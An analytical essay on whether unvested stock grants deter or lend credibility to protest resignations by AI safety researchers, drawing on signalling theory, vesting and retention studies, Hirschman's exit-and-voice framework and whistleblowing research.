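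David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his departure in an Atlantic essay on 3 October. A week later, he called OpenAI's culture broken in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

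| Researcher | Company and date | Time there | Stated reason | Stock lost or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | "Interconnected crises" beyond AI alone, and constant pressure to set aside what matters most | No figure reported |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Not given | Advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would lead the company to override its own rules | No figure reported |
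| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Four months | A race to self-improving AI that could kill everyone | Lost his whole Anthropic grant, kept OpenAI stock; values not disclosed |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Three and a half years | A sprint from launch to launch that leaves too little room for care | No figure reported |

Only Coxon is known to have forfeited a grant, and outsiders can't tell how much it was worth. The others very probably forfeited something too, since refresh grants mean that nearly all employees have some unvested stock.

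Robinson may well have kept more than he lost. After three and a half years, seven-eighths of an ordinary four-year hiring grant would have vested, and OpenAI's valuation has risen about tenfold since early 2024. Mills makes a similar point about researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably left with vested stock.

The table leaves out dismissed employees. In early October 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three alignment and safety researchers, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Dismissed employees don't choose to forfeit their stock, so the loss reveals little about what they believe. At most, it suggests that someone who objected openly had been willing to risk the stock.

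### Costly signalling

A researcher can claim to fear her employer's work even if she doesn't. Someone leaving because she is bored or a manager has sidelined her might cite safety because it sounds better. Sceptics also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful. Huamani (2026) mentions this suspicion in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and Coxon had anticipated it by writing that his warning was not a marketing stunt.

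Outsiders can't see what a researcher believes, but they can sometimes infer it from what she gives up. Economists call this costly signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can't observe a job applicant's ability, but a degree can be good evidence of it, even if the applicant learned nothing useful. Studying takes more effort for less able people, so fewer of them find a degree worthwhile.

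A signal is informative only if sending it is harder or more rewarding for some people than for others. If everyone found a degree equally hard to earn and equally rewarding, employers would learn nothing from it. Two researchers with identical grants lose the same amount by resigning, but a sincere one gains more because she stops contributing to something she thinks is dangerous and can warn people about it. An insincere researcher doesn't value either of those things much, so a smaller loss should be enough to keep her in her job.

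Suppose 200 researchers at a company say they think its work is dangerous, and half of them mean it. If resigning costs nothing, 20 of the sincere researchers and 10 of the insincere ones resign in protest. If resigning means forfeiting a large grant, 10 of the sincere researchers and one of the insincere ones resign.

| | Resigning is free | Resigning is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere researchers who resign, out of 100 | 20 | 10 |
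| Insincere researchers who resign, out of 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Sincere share of those who resign | 67% | 91% |
| Sincere share of those who stay | 47% | 48% |

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which in this case is:

Odds of sincerity after resigning = odds before × (chance that a sincere person resigns ÷ chance that an insincere person resigns)

Suppose the odds that a researcher is sincere start at 1 to 1. If sincere researchers are twice as likely to resign as insincere ones, a resignation raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability. If they are ten times as likely, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or 91%. Both ratios are invented, and the resulting probabilities depend on them.

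How much a resignation proves also depends on what an outsider already believed about the researcher. If the outsider thought she was only 20% likely to be sincere, resigning without giving up stock would raise that to 33%, and giving up stock would raise it to 71%. If she had published on AI risk for years and the outsider already put the figure at 90%, it would rise to 95% or 99%. The forfeited money therefore matters most when the outsider knows little else about her.

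A larger loss isn't always better evidence. If the grant were so valuable that nobody resigned, outsiders would learn nothing about who was sincere.

### The loss comes from leaving, whatever the reason

Giving up unvested stock doesn't by itself prove that a researcher's protest is sincere. That inference depends on insincere people rarely resigning when it is expensive, but people also leave well-paid jobs because of illness, exhaustion, family or a quarrel, and they forfeit the same stock as a protester. Once they have decided to go, blaming the company's safety record doesn't increase the amount they forfeit. The criticism may still harm them in other ways, because some employers won't hire critics and former colleagues may resent them.

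Coxon left two months before he would have collected the first eighth of his grant. Someone who was merely tired of the job would have had good reason to stay for it. That eighth is a small part of what he lost, but ordinary motives make it harder to explain why he gave it up than why he gave up the rest. A sincere objector has a reason not to wait, since each extra week means more work on what she objects to. Coxon may also have wanted to speak before the listing, when the company was getting a lot of attention, which would fit either a sincere motive or a wish for publicity.

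### Fame, funding and new jobs

Only the net loss counts as evidence. A new employer may replace part of the forfeited stock, and supporters may give money, as a LessWrong user hoped to arrange for Daniel Kokotajlo. If a researcher gives up $4 million and expects a new employer to replace $3.5 million of it, her resignation is evidence that she was willing to lose $500,000.

The financial value of fame is harder to estimate. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani, and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with Coxon. Attention to AI risk surged in the following days, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, also credit AI company chief executives who called for a slowdown. A person with that much attention can probably find paid speaking work, a book contract or donors.

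Coxon's fame casts doubt on his motives only to the extent that he expected it when he resigned. He can't have counted on his post reaching 100 million people, because hardly any do. A sincere protester also wants an audience, because a warning is useless without one, so seeking attention is poor evidence of insincerity. It counts against a protester only if she seems to want attention more than she wants the company to change. Sharma, who planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, gave little sign of that.

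### Wealth already held

Forfeiting the same amount is a much smaller sacrifice for a rich person. A researcher with $50 million in other assets who gives up a $2 million grant loses about 4% of her wealth. Kokotajlo believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Readers of Robinson's essay raised this objection. 爱范儿, a Chinese technology publication, quotes several of them in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). One proposed that anyone who announces that they are leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. Another imagined such a person saying that he had made enough money in AI and could now speak freely about it.

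Disclosure would help outsiders judge a researcher's sacrifice. They need to know what she forfeited, what she kept and what her next job pays, and almost none of this is public for the four people in the table. But publishing one's wealth is unpleasant and can be risky. If only critics had to do it, speaking out would become harder, while colleagues who praised the company could keep their holdings private.

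A protester's wealth is a weaker reason to dismiss the protest than it seems. Wealth explains how Robinson could afford to leave, if he was wealthy, but it doesn't explain why he wrote the essay. A rich researcher who didn't care about safety could retire quietly, or stay and get richer. If people dismiss every critic who can afford to resign, they will hear from very few, because many who can't afford to will still be in their jobs. A rich person's resignation is still evidence, but it is weaker, closer to the 67% in the example than the 91%.

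### Coxon's remaining stake in OpenAI

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by inflating Anthropic's valuation. That is true, but his OpenAI shares could rise if dire warnings really do make investors value AI companies more highly, or if his criticism drives customers, recruits or investors from Anthropic to OpenAI.

His statements don't fit either motive well. He criticized both companies, and he was harsher about OpenAI on one point because he thought Anthropic's staff at least understood the danger. At Stanford he proposed a limit on training that would almost certainly reduce the value of both. Arguing for it while he still held shares supports his sincerity, perhaps as much as forfeiting the grant does. Readers would have more reason for caution if he ever argued that OpenAI is the safer company.

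### A sincere researcher can still be wrong

Even if an outsider were certain that Coxon was sincere, she would know only that he believed his warning. To decide whether it was true, she would still have to assess his evidence and judgment, which forfeiting stock does not improve.

Coxon's post claimed that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An employee is well placed to know what his colleagues think, and two of them confirmed much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Coxon's other claim, that the companies are heading for disaster, is a forecast. He knew the technology well, but he had seen no particular failure at Anthropic that would settle the question.

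How much Robinson gave up is not public, so his resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity. But he had overseen the safety reports for a dozen launches, and he was describing how OpenAI prepares them. On that subject, his account is probably better evidence than that of a researcher who forfeited a larger grant but worked on something else.

A high cost of resigning can even give the public a less accurate impression of what researchers believe. Suppose five equally well-informed researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, an average of about 15%. If resigning is cheap, perhaps the two most worried leave, and the public hears an average of 30%. If it is expensive, only the one at 40% leaves. All five are sincere, but the public then hears only the most extreme estimate, which is not necessarily the most accurate.

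The remedy is to ask people who didn't resign. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents didn't have to give up any stock to take part. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and the figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Both figures are alarming, but lower than Coxon's post might suggest.

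### People who stay

In the worked example, staying is hardly evidence of insincerity, even if resigning at great cost is good evidence of sincerity. When resigning is costly, 90 of the 100 sincere researchers stay, and so do 99 of the 100 insincere ones. An outsider who learns that someone stayed should lower her estimate of the probability that the person is sincere from 50% to 48%.

Staying would be much stronger evidence of insincerity if nearly every sincere person resigned. If 90 of the 100 sincere researchers left and only one insincere researcher did, sincere people would make up just 9% of those remaining. But a sincere researcher can have many reasons to stay, including a mortgage, a work visa or a belief that she can make the company safer from inside. The theory Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff, that no rival would act as responsibly, is one such reason, whether or not it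 is correct.

Hubinger and Marks show that some employees who stay are concerned. Hubinger wrote publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. That statement was unlikely to attract investors weeks before a listing. He and Marks probably had unvested stock that they would have lost if Anthropic had dismissed them for speaking. How much they risked depends on how likely dismissal was, which outsiders can't easily judge.

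### The people who never appear among the cases

Everyone in the table resigned, so the cost of leaving did not stop any of them. A researcher who wanted to resign in protest but stayed to keep her stock would not appear in it. Adding more resignations would not fix this, because the table would still omit everyone who stayed for the money.

In the worked example, ten sincere researchers stay only because resigning would cost them money. They do the same work as before and may never tell anyone outside that they are worried. The outsider sees 11 resignations instead of 30. She can be more confident that each person who left was sincere, but she has lost most of her information about how many of those who remain are worried.

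The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of concern at a company, especially when its share price is rising. Employees then give up more money by resigning, so fewer may do it even if all of them are as worried as before. An outsider could easily mistake the drop in resignations for growing confidence in the company's safety.

Public cases also leave out researchers who quit over safety and say nothing, and those who write a short farewell that no journalist picks up. Well-known cases tend to involve a striking letter, a famous newspaper or a viral post, so they overrepresent people who write well and don't mind attention.

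A petition gives a rough idea of how much employee concern doesn't show up in resignations. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Supporting such tools is far from believing that one should quit, and many signatories surely never considered quitting. Some may have considered it and decided they couldn't afford to, but an outsider can't determine how many from the letter or the list of people who resigned.

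## Does unvested stock keep people from leaving?

Employees with a lot of unvested stock may well resign less often than their colleagues, but that alone wouldn't show that they stay to avoid forfeiting it. If they do stay for that reason, a researcher with $12.5 million unvested would become more likely to resign once it all vested, even if her work, her colleagues and her opinion of the company stayed the same.

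Comparing employees with large grants to those with small ones can't show whether unvested stock keeps people from leaving. Companies give the largest grants to the employees they most want to keep, who tend to have interesting work and managers who listen to them, and who might have stayed anyway. People who already believe in a company are also more willing to take much of their pay in its shares. And when the share price rises, employees have more to forfeit, but the company is also thriving and may be a more exciting place to work.

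The comparison can also hide a real effect. Companies often make a large grant to someone because a rival is trying to hire her. Suppose a fifth of these employees leave each year, compared with a tenth of everyone else. The large grants would then seem to drive people away, even if half of the employees who received them would have left without the grants.

In an ideal experiment, a company would pick half its researchers at random, vest all their stock at once and compare how many people left from each half. No company is likely to try this, but an accounting change in the 2000s did something similar for chief executives.

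### When companies dropped the vesting period

Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 723 companies that suddenly eliminated the vesting periods on their stock options. A new American accounting standard, FAS 123-R, was about to require companies to deduct the cost of unvested options from their reported profits. Companies could avoid most of that deduction if the options vested before the standard took effect, so they had a reason to speed up vesting that was unrelated to whether their chief executive wanted to leave.

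The change let chief executives keep 33% more options when they left. Their voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21%. An earlier draft, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), used a slightly different sample and estimated the extra equity at $1.5 million per chief executive, about one year's average stock pay at OpenAI.

The date the standard took effect depended on when each company's financial year ended, so Jochem and colleagues could compare companies that had reached the deadline with others that hadn't. This helps rule out the possibility that chief executives left because it was a good time to change jobs. It does less to rule out the possibility that they were already planning to leave, because each company chose whether to speed up vesting and a departing chief executive could have pressed the board to do it.

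This is still the best evidence that forfeiture itself keeps people from leaving, because the cost of leaving changed while the jobs stayed much the same. But part of the jump in departures may have been a backlog of chief executives who had been waiting for their options to vest and could now all leave at once. Departures may have fallen again afterwards, so the jump doesn't show how many of them would have stayed for good under the old terms.

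### Leaving later or never leaving

Ordinary employees seem mostly to delay leaving. In *The option to quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied companies that had granted a large number of options to a broad range of staff. Turnover fell after the grant, but in the third year after the grant year it rose by as much as it had fallen over the previous three years combined.

Suppose a company normally loses 100 employees a year. After a large grant, it might lose 90 in each of the first three years and 130 in the fourth. It would still lose 400 people over the four years, but 30 of them would leave later than they would have without the grant.

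Companies that make large grants may be doing well, which would reduce departures anyway. Aldatmaz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the options from the effect of company performance by using unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, and found evidence consistent with the options having caused the fall in turnover. But a surprise rise in the share price is also good news about the company, which can persuade people to stay whether or not they hold options. Their test therefore isolates the effect of options less well than the one based on the accounting change.

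Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, compared individual employees' departures with their vesting dates. Option owners quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher shortly after vesting. If 10 in every 1,000 normally quit in a month, that would rise to 19 to 34. From the size of this increase, Gong and colleagues estimate that people put off leaving by three to five months. The increase appeared only in voluntary departures, so dismissals on the same dates can't explain it. It was also larger when the options were worth more.

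The three to five months measure only delay, because anyone the options persuaded never to leave would not show up in the bulge. The results for broad grants suggest there are few such people, at least over four years.

At AI companies, refresh grants may prevent the wave of departures in the third year. An employee could then put off leaving several times, for a short while each time, and end up staying for years. Or she could realise that she'll lose something whenever she goes, and stop waiting. With monthly or quarterly vesting, no single date after any cliff is worth waiting for as much as the ones Gong and colleagues may have had in their data. The rise in departures after each date would therefore be smaller and harder to detect, even if the stock as a whole kept many people in their jobs.

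### Stock pay and outside offers

The economist Paul Oyer argued in 2004 that stock can retain people by keeping their pay in line with what other employers would offer. Share prices in an industry tend to rise and fall together, along with demand for its workers. Renegotiating everyone's salary whenever the market moves is costly, but the value of stock adjusts by itself. When rivals offer more in a boom, the stock an employee already holds has gone up too. Her stock loses value in a slump, but rivals are then offering less as well.

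Retention may explain why companies give stock to ordinary employees. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) points out that these employees have a trivial effect on the firm's value, so reducing turnover is a more plausible motive than encouraging effort. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer tested several motives using three sets of data on grants to middle managers. They rejected motivating staff as an explanation. The data were consistent with retention and with sorting, in which options attract people who are optimistic about the company. Their results concern why companies grant options, and options granted to retain staff may still fail to do so.

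Oyer's argument implies that a boom in AI could greatly raise the cost of a protest resignation for someone leaving the industry, while barely changing the cost of moving to a rival. If pay doubles across the industry, a researcher whose grant has also doubled can probably join a rival without losing much. A colleague who wants to leave for a nonprofit would forfeit twice as much as before, and the rivals' higher offers wouldn't help her.

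Stock might also discourage people from joining a group resignation. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which skilled workers who leave damage the firm's prospects, which leads others to leave too. Vesting equity and bonus pools counteract this because they pay the remaining workers more when others leave. A fixed bonus pool, for example, is split among fewer people.

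Employees who stayed at Anthropic would gain very little from the stock that resigning colleagues forfeited. If the holders of a tenth of the company's 1.03 billion RSUs resigned, they would forfeit 103 million units, equal to less than 1% of the shares outstanding. A walkout on that scale could easily lower the share price enough to cost the remaining employees more than they gained.

### Retention at the AI companies

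The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), an investment firm that tracks careers through public profiles and other data. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figures cover employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 and show how many were still at the same company two years later. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures on researchers and advanced engineers from Zeki Data, a British firm. OODA Loop reports another set of SignalFire figures, on engineers.

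| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired for each one lost (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |

Apart from DeepMind's, Zeki's ratios are for 2025.

The two-year figures imply that Anthropic lost about 11% of the group each year and OpenAI about 18%. SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%, so Anthropic's rate was not unusually low, though the two figures cover different kinds of staff. The 2026 report does not update the retention rates for AI companies. The 2025 rates describe people who were hired when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value and who had far less to forfeit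 than its staff do now.

The ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of retention, because a company can raise it just by hiring faster. If two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 50 a year, but one hires 1,100 a year and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their researchers are equally likely to leave.

Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction, putting annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply departures equal to about 7% of the staff Anthropic had at the start of the year, and about 21% for OpenAI. These figures fit SignalFire's retention rates well enough to be believable. The ratio of 2.68 is not believable, because at the same rate of growth it implies that Anthropic lost about 90% of its starting number in a year. SignalFire and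 Zeki must be counting different people, or missing many of them. Zeki acknowledges that its count of 20,900 people at ten companies, which is based on public sources, may be too low.

Even accurate rates wouldn't isolate the effect of stock. All four companies pay researchers partly in stock, so something else must account for much of the difference between them. One possibility is that Anthropic hires people who care less about money. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, although most candidates can guess which answer it prefers. OODA Loop notes that Dario Amodei also declined to match Meta's largest offers in 2025.

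Stock can also motivate people to leave. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving partly for cash-heavy offers and partly for stock in OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both still unlisted. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore joined a competitor that could offer them a replacement grant, so their departures are a poor guide to what someone would do if she had to forfeit her stock without a replacement.

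The companies clearly worry about losing people. *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (Human Resources Director, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October 2026 filing, which describes the company as "highly dependent" on its co-founders, senior managers and key technical employees. That dependence gives Anthropic a motive to use stock for retention, but acknowledging it is not the same as saying that the company does so. OpenAI came closer to saying so when Altman attributed its 2025 bonuses to competition for talent, but it did not give retention as its reason for dropping its vesting cliff.

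### Departures after a listing

On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether its newly rich staff would leave. The best-known evidence from other companies is a 2015 study by the economist Shai Bernstein, who compared firms that went public between 1985 and 2003 with firms that filed to do so but withdrew. The two groups may differ in other ways, so he used swings in the Nasdaq index shortly after each filing, because a falling market makes firms more likely to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their inventors.

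Bernstein found that skilled inventors left after their firms went public and that those who stayed produced less valuable patents, although the newly public firms also attracted new inventors. He traced people through their patents, so he could see inventors who moved to another firm and kept patenting, but not those who gave up inventing, such as a researcher who resigned to campaign against her former employer.

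His result doesn't directly test whether forfeiture retains people. A listing makes vested stock easier to sell, but it leaves unvested stock unvested and may raise its value. A listing can also change the work. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If many researchers leave in 2027, some may go because they can finally afford to and others because they no longer like working there.

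Anthropic's staff could also sell some stock before the listing. Wilson cites an estimate that employees and early investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold $14 billion of shares over five years. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion of that, leaving less than $5 billion for everyone else. The listing was therefore a much bigger change for Anthropic's staff than the earlier sales, but most of that change is still to come, because the lock-up let them sell only a tenth of their stock at first.

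By 5 December, Anthropic had been public for 16 days. If its 5,300 employees were leaving at the 11% annual rate implied by SignalFire's figures, about 25 would have left in that time. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing even a doubling to 50, since many people take months to update a public profile and few tell the press they have left. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, but he had resigned ten weeks earlier. A useful comparison with Bernstein's firms will need at least a year or two of departures, including the months after the lock-up ends.

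### From ordinary quits to protest

The studies of vesting cover chief executives and employees who quit for ordinary reasons, and neither group is much like people who resign in protest. A chief executive who dislikes how her company behaves can usually change it, and if she leaves, she may be ready to retire. Most ordinary employees who quit are looking for better pay, a better job or a different city. Someone for whom money is one of the main reasons to leave has a strong reason to wait until the stock vests.

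A person moved by conscience may respond less to unvested stock. Suppose three researchers object to their employer's work and each has $2 million unvested. The first would give up to $5 million to leave, the second up to $1 million and the third up to $100,000. Only the first resigns. If each had $500,000 unvested, the second would resign too. The smaller grant changes only the second researcher's decision, so the effect across a company depends on how many people are like her. We can't learn that number from public resignations, because they come mostly from people like the first.

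Coxon left before his first stock vested, whereas many of the employees Gong and colleagues studied waited for theirs. His case alone doesn't show that protesters generally ignore vesting dates, and a researcher who did wait would have little reason to mention it.

The size of the grants at AI companies makes the comparison harder still. Gong and colleagues found a larger effect when the options were worth more, which suggests that multimillion-dollar grants could hold people for longer. But many people with such grants are already rich, which may weaken the effect.

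Delay also does more harm when someone is leaving in protest. If an engineer puts off a move to another company by four months, her employer gets four more months of work and little else changes. If a researcher learns in March of a serious flaw in a model that her company will release in May, and stays until her stock vests in July, her warning comes too late to affect the release. She might not even resign in July, because the company may have fixed the flaw, she may have got used to the risk, or a refresh grant may have given her another reason to wait.

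### Records that would settle the question

AI companies already have most of the necessary data, including when each employee's grants vest, how much is unvested and when the employee leaves. They could check whether resignations bunch after vesting dates, as Gong and colleagues did, and whether people with more unvested stock respond more strongly when the share price jumps. They would have to follow the same employees for several years to tell those who leave late from those who never leave. Companies have little reason to publish the results, which could help rivals and could embarrass the company if they showed that many staff were staying only until their stock vested.

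Outsiders could do a rougher version using public profiles, which often give the months in which a person joined and left. SignalFire or Zeki could count departures by length of service and, at a company with a one-year cliff, look for a jump just after 12 months. OpenAI's move to a six-month cliff in April 2025 would make this test more convincing. If the change applied only to new hires, departures should have jumped after six months among people who joined that May, but after 12 months among those who joined in March. It would be hard to explain that difference by how much people liked their jobs.

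These methods would work for resignations in general, but protest resignations are probably too rare for them. Suppose 12 researchers resigned in protest in a year from companies with quarterly vesting. If vesting dates made no difference, about four would leave in the month after a vesting date. If people were twice as likely to leave in those months as in others, the expected number would be six, but six or more would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

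An anonymous survey of current staff would reach many more people, including those who never resigned. It could ask whether they had considered leaving over safety in the past year, how much unvested stock they held, and whether they would have left if it had all vested. People don't always know their own motives, and some might find it easier to blame the stock than to admit they had doubts about leaving. Their answers would be more useful if the survey also recorded vesting dates, so whoever ran it could check a year later who had left and when.

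## Leaving or objecting from inside

A researcher who worries about her employer's work can also stay and object, by arguing with her managers, writing to the board or criticizing the company in public. The standard account of this choice is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a political party or a government gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice.

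### Hirschman on exit and voice

Hirschman started with Nigeria's railways, which gave poor service even though trucks competed with them for long-distance freight. He argued that this competition had made the railways less likely to improve, the opposite of what economists would normally expect. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to trucks. The railways could rely on public money, so losing these customers didn't force them to change, and the customers who remained complained less.

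If leaving is easy, an AI company could lose its internal critics. The researchers most worried about safety have the strongest reason to leave and are also the most likely to object if they stay. OpenAI lost a group of such people when some of its staff left to found Anthropic.

A barrier to exit can strengthen voice. Hirschman thought loyalty often worked like this, because a loyal member puts off leaving and uses the time to push for reform. Unvested stock might have a similar effect on a researcher who feels no loyalty. If she is going to stay at the company for two more years anyway, she may as well try to improve it.

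But Hirschman also thought that people listen more to a critic who might leave. Managers can ignore an unhappy researcher if they are sure she will stay. He thought voice works best when members could leave but are reluctant to. He warned that very heavy penalties for leaving can also suppress voice, because members won't threaten to leave if they expect the threat itself to trigger the penalty.

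An organisation can also tolerate critics without heeding them. Hirschman discusses officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, which soothed the doubters' consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. A company's safety team could end up in the same position if managers expect it to object to every release and plan to go ahead regardless.

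### Why American officials left quietly

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck asked why senior American officials who resigned so rarely told the public what they objected to. They counted an official as a protester if he criticized the government in a way that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", from six months before resigning to two years after. Shapiro (1976) gives their figures for the twentieth century in a review of the book.

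| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning officials who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later did so | 20% | 41.7% |

In the United States, 11.8% of officials who resigned in protest returned to government in any capacity, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck blamed an ethic of "team play" that made later employers in government distrust anyone who had criticized a former chief. British ministers normally kept their seats in Parliament when they resigned, so they still had a job, a platform and a political following of their own. Weisband and Franck wanted to give American officials the same protection by filling the cabinet with members of Congress.

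The American percentages would fit a group of 34 protesters in which four returned to government, one of them to an equal post. In a group that small, the percentages could have changed noticeably if a few careers had gone differently. Shapiro also objects that the figures can't show why a protester never came back. The president's party might have lost office, or the protester might no longer have wanted to work in government.

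Protest resignations became more common during Donald Trump's first term. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counts more than 100 federal officials who resigned on principle in that period.

A departing AI researcher forfeits the same unvested stock whether or not she protests, but the career penalty that Weisband and Franck describe falls only on people who speak out. That penalty would matter most to someone who hopes to work at another AI company, and least to someone moving to an organisation that welcomes critics. Savings can let a researcher live without her former colleagues' goodwill, as a seat in Parliament did to some extent for a British minister who resigned.

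### What an objection costs in expectation

Unvested stock also makes it more expensive to object without resigning, because a company that dismisses a critic normally keeps her unvested stock. The invented researcher still has $12.5 million of her $20 million grant unvested after 18 months. If objecting inside the company carries a 10% risk of dismissal, and criticizing it publicly while still employed carries a 60% risk, her expected loss is $1.25 million for the internal objection and $7.5 million for the public criticism. Both probabilities are invented, and the real ones would vary by company and manager.

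| What she does | Chance of losing her job | Expected loss with $12.5 million unvested | Expected loss with $2.5 million unvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects internally | 10% | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| Dissents publicly | 60% | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Resigns | 100% | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |

The last column shows her position if the share price had not changed since she joined. In that case, going public instead of objecting internally would add $1.25 million to her expected loss, compared with $6.25 million at the higher price. A rising share price therefore pushes a worried researcher towards quieter forms of objection, even if she is just as willing as before to be unpopular.

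An expected loss is an average over many people in her position. She will lose either everything or nothing, and a cautious person may mind a 10% chance of losing $12.5 million more than a certain loss of $1.25 million. Legal protection for whistleblowers can lower the risk for some kinds of disclosure, but the table leaves out milder punishments, such as smaller refresh grants or duller work.

Objecting internally costs her far less than resigning, and another $1.25 million of her stock vests in every quarter she remains. If she spends a quarter writing memos and still has her job at the end of it, the newly vested stock equals the expected cost of objecting. Internal objection is therefore as attractive to someone who wants to feel that she is doing something while her stock vests as it is to someone who sincerely wants to change the company.

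Her objection could also cost her money if it succeeds. If she persuades the company to delay a model and the delay lowers the share price by 4%, her 100,000 unvested shares lose $500,000 in value. Any colleague who backed her and holds the same number of shares loses as much. Someone who has resigned bears this loss only on the shares she kept, not on the stock she forfeited.

The unvested stock also weakens her threats to quit. If she tells her manager she'll leave unless the company runs more tests, the manager can work out that she would lose $12.5 million and may not believe her. An offer from another employer would make the threat more believable, as Google's offer did for the Meta engineer. So unvested stock gives her Hirschman's reason to stay and object, but it also makes objecting risky and removes much of her leverage.

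### Stock options and silence about fraud

Outsiders can't usually study people who kept quiet at work, because nothing shows that they had anything to report. Companies that misreported their finances are a partial exception. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, compared the stock options that such companies gave ordinary staff with those granted by similar companies, and with their own grants in other years. Fortune (2017) describes a sample of 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Posner (2016) counts 784 shareholder class actions, presumably because some firms faced more than one.

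According to the finance magazine CFO, misreporting firms granted rank-and-file employees options worth an average of 2.49% of total shares between the start of the violation and its discovery, compared with 1.62% at similar firms. Fortune reports a difference of only 14%, possibly after adjusting for other differences between the firms, and a 32% fall in grants once the misreporting stopped.

During the violation, misreporting firms that no employee exposed granted options averaging 2.44% of their shares, 78% more than the 1.37% granted by firms that an employee exposed. Call and colleagues conclude that companies use options to discourage employees from speaking up.

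That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) calls the evidence largely circumstantial and wants further research to rule out other explanations. Fast-growing companies may both grant more options and face more pressure to exaggerate their results. Companies with few options to hand out may already have been struggling, with angrier staff who had less to lose by talking. The sample also includes only companies whose misreporting came to light. It would miss any company where options kept all the employees silent and the misreporting was never discovered, so the true effect could be larger than the study suggests.

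The study also doesn't show that employees kept quiet to avoid forfeiting unvested options. Exposing a fraud lowers the share price, so employees would lose money on vested options too. An option can lose all its value in a moderate fall. If the exercise price is $20 and the share price drops from $30 to $20, the option's value goes from $10 to nothing, while an RSU loses a third. That risk is much smaller for Anthropic's options because their exercise prices are low.

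*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, cites a finding by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) that unrestricted stock reduces whistleblowing too. People can keep unrestricted stock when they leave, which suggests that concern for the share price can silence employees even without the threat of forfeiture. The paper also presents the opposing argument that employees who hold stock for many years might be more willing to report fraud, because stopping it early benefits shareholders in the long run.

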